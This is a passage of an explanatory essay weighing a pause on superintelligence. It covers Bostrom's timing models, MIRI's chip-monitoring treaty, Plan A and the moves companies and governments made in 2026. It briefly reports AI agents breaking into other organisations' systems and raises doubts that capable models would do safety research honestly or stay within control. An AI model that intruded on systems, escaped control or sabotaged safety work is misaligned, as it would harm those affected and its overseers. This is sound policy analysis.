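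The Institute's plan has the weakness that Krueger sees in any attempt to stop at the right moment, because someone has to set the thresholds before anyone knows where the danger lies. A reader of Fist and Khan's shorter version objected that the Institute also wants to extend America's lead in AI, which seems to require the same work that pacing should restrain. The conflict is only partial. Much of the plan for extending the lead consists of tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow China down without speeding up American labs, but it also includes more electricity and data centres for those labs.

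### Not stopping at all

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from illnesses that a superintelligence might cure. In his paper, he looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest expected lives, and leaves future generations out of the calculation.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

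The next model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die of other causes before the launch. The best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is today's yearly death rate and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

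In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is only 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. A year's wait would raise the chance of success from 80% to about 82%, a relative gain of roughly 2.5%. But with 40 years of remaining life, 2.5% of people die each year in the model, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel from the start. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

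The model overestimates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a realistic average of 40 remaining years of life but puts too many deaths in the early years, when most people alive today will die decades from now. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population and less than a third of the model's rate. Using 0.75% in the formula and leaving everything else unchanged lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since death rates rise as today's population ages, but it would still be years.

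Bostrom then adds the safety windfall. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety work cuts it by only 5% a year until then. If someone could freely choose the dates, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pause advocates want nearly the reverse, because they would slow down before AGI is built.

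Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work could move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempted national security, to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Enforcement could require a powerful apparatus of control, and a temporary pause could become permanent. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

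Pause advocates reply that several of these objections describe a failed pause. They say a successful one would also limit chips and algorithms, and that governments control nuclear material without having become totalitarian. But these two replies are in tension, because a pause that covers algorithms and, eventually, home computers needs much more intrusive inspection than one that covers a few large data centres.

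In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of question. He argues that most people care about their descendants and humanity's survival, and would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability by presenting reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom states the limits of his question plainly, but a politician who remembers only the 97% figure will miss them.

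Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research, because researchers learn what works by trying it on the newest models and would have only old ones to study during a pause. Since no general pause followed, nobody has tested this directly, but later experience supports part of it. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers on a safety problem in 2026 did work that the models of 2023 could not have done. However, three more years of new models did not bring alignment under control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Belrose's argument is also weaker against a pause today, because researchers would keep models that can already help them.

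### What the disagreement turns on

Anyone who wants to wait needs a warning that arrives in time and is clear enough to act on. Bostrom models safety tests in which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Repeated tests would expose a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. That may not matter to someone who would accept either risk for the sake of a much longer life. Pause advocates do not want to rely on a late warning partly because such tests are useless to anyone who thinks both risks are far too high.

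A later pause also has to reduce risk more than an earlier one would. In Bostrom's model it does, because he assumes that risk falls many times faster once researchers have the real system. Without that faster progress, safety would be little reason to hurry toward AGI. The Claude experiment suggests that some of the faster progress has already begun. This helps both sides, because a pause now could use it and stronger models might add more. Nobody knows how much more, or whether a model good enough to provide it could be trusted to do the work honestly.

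Finally, people disagree about how much harm a delay would do. At the present rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year pause, though only the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented count against pausing. Those deaths matter a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects a cure for ageing. But Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction, on a view that gives full weight to future generations.

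## Whether a stop could be agreed and enforced

A stop works only if nearly everyone able to build frontier AI takes part and has some way of knowing that the others have stopped. Many critics, including some who take the danger seriously, doubt that governments could arrange this.

### What critics say would go wrong

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI but expects rivals to carry on. A global pause isn't achievable without China, and he thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. He points out that Anthropic's report never mentions China.

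Anthropic concedes that cheating would be hard to detect. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly kept training could take the lead. Governments have built ways to verify compliance with arms treaties, but Anthropic notes that this took decades.

The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2026 that the number of countries, companies and other organisations able to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast. He also saw little reason to expect people to get dramatically better at controlling AI soon, so there would be little to gain by waiting. One reader answered that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, and attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. Another pointed out that states have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government,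 and someone replied that the ingredients of a bomb are far scarcer than those of AI.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Mowshowitz recounts two further objections to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, thought only a global body with "essentially unchecked power" could enforce the prohibition. Ball also found its safety condition too vague and could not see how existing research would continue under the prohibition. Max Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

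Tegmark's reply is a good defence of signing the statement, but it doesn't show that a ban could work, which would require someone to write the rules.

### A treaty built around chips

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would limit things that inspectors can count, so that nobody has to recognise a superintelligence. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run.

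These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold in PauseAI's treaty, and MIRI notes that about 30 models had already passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Inspectors cannot enforce the limits unless they know where the chips are, so countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to some university labs. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese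 company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant hardware could later distinguish training a model from running a finished one. They would not rely on countries to volunteer their chips, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

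The agreement also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general AI, better chips, and training spread across many small sites, which could get around the 16-chip rule. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars stay legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. They think governments could monitor a group that small through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

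An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A training run in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members could demand inspections at short notice and would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility with cyber or military force.

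Unanimity protects each power from the other, but it seems to let either one block a finding that it has cheated. The agreement still allows both countries to keep their own intelligence operations and act on credible evidence. In a serious dispute, the agreement would therefore rest on the same threats that deter the two countries today, though each would know much more about the other's chips.

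Two vetoes also partly address Ball's fear of unchecked power, at least for Americans and Chinese. Other countries would have much less say. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build a superintelligence fairly soon.

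Scher and colleagues largely agree with the critics about rivals. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect the two countries to get nearly every other country to join by offering access to AI and security guarantees and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

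They first published the agreement in November 2025 and believed it would work if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that new AI methods could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. The agreement controls training, but they warned that once AI can do much of the research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive monitoring. That warning has since become more pressing because agents at Anthropic and OpenAI already do part of this research, so an agreement signed in December 2026 would probably need such controls from the beginning. Tracking the few people with the right skills also helps less if AI agents can do their work.

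### How better algorithms erode a limit

Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same result takes a third as much computing. A result that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need

10^25 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

after three years. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would take to produce it. It assumes that each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its maximum.

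| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 40 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 6 months |

During the third year, the result falls below 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned. A training run of that size would still need approval, but a small lab that didn't ask might escape notice. Regulators could lower the limits every year, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters too. Dividing the 16-chip limit by 27 gives about 0.6 of an H100, equivalent to a handful of home computers at most. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

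The factor of three, which Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, is a historical average. A single discovery can have a much larger effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

The estimate was also made before AI did much AI research. By Cotra's simple calculation, a company whose overall rate of progress has doubled must be improving its algorithms about three times as fast as before. If that held across the field, efficiency would rise 27-fold a year, and the erosion the table shows over its first three years would happen in one. This is a rough extrapolation from one company working at full speed, and an agreement that restricted research would slow progress down.

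Small clusters may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. A commenter discussing a rival plan estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing. If so, a hidden lab with 16 chips would miss much of the gain. Even so, a fixed cap on training compute probably can't hold for decades by itself. To last, the agreement also needs its limits on research, which are the hardest part to check.

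### Plan A

*AI 2040*, the rival plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to Semafor, the plan includes a temporary pause in frontier research. After that, AI would keep improving, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human minds, keep these in guarded data centres and use them for alignment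 research.

MIRI's agreement would hold AI roughly at its current level, potentially for decades. Plan A doubts that any treaty would last that long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. Plan A therefore proposes using the time a treaty provides to make AI safe before the treaty collapses. That makes sense only if AI about as capable as the best human minds can help solve alignment without escaping control. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble.

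*Plan A* estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that each side hides the rest, and calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, and would struggle to use legal AI systems for its research without being detected. These estimates concern a programme designed to stay hidden, and *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about it and remain substantially uncertain.

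Under Plan A, the world would also keep building chips, so if the deal broke down, both countries could race with far more computing power than they have now. MIRI's agreement mostly avoids this problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the problem matters little to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to cause human extinction, but a lot to someone who puts that risk at 10% and expects a shortage of chips to prevent an intelligence explosion. Plan A's answer is to let each country disable the other's chips. For example, the United States might put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, with chips that would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission, though it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to this.

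China has a simpler reason to agree. It is behind the United States, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Goldstein suspects that Beijing wants safeguards in order to reduce the American lead, but that motive would also give China a reason to sign. It may be harder to persuade the United States to give up its lead, a loss that Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

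Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. There was no way to verify this, so the offer did not require Anthropic to slow down at the time. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that in February the company had dropped a promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, was scathing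 about the June offer, complaining that Anthropic wanted the government to save people from Anthropic (Outlook Business, *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*).

Company leaders spoke more openly about slowing down after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises a three-step plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in September. Companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI development, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

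Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. This is the closest any company came in 2026 to the inspections a treaty would need, although Anthropic invited the evaluators itself, whereas treaty inspectors would be sent by foreign governments. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. The export controls serve the same aim by protecting an American lead, which MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both give up.

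Heads of state also called for control of frontier AI in September, but a stop depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). But a binding version that required only audits and oversight would still let companies develop frontier AI.

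The two governments did set up a hotline that month for reporting AI incidents. MIRI's suggested path to its agreement includes similar secure channels between senior officials, well before any limits on training. The hotline is a small but plausible first step, though a government can share news of accidents without letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

In November, Anthropic chose on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely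 more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks.

Anthropic's decision shows that a leading company can give up some time without waiting for its rivals, even while preparing to sell shares to the public. Competition therefore leaves more room for caution than Kaplan's remark in February suggested. But the decision does not show whether other companies would follow, or whether an inspector could catch a company that only pretended to stop.

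The forecast is also weak evidence against a coordinated stop, because rivals carry on when one company waits but would wait too under a working agreement. But an agreement that postponed only pretraining, like the pause proposed in 2023, would not restrict the automation of research.
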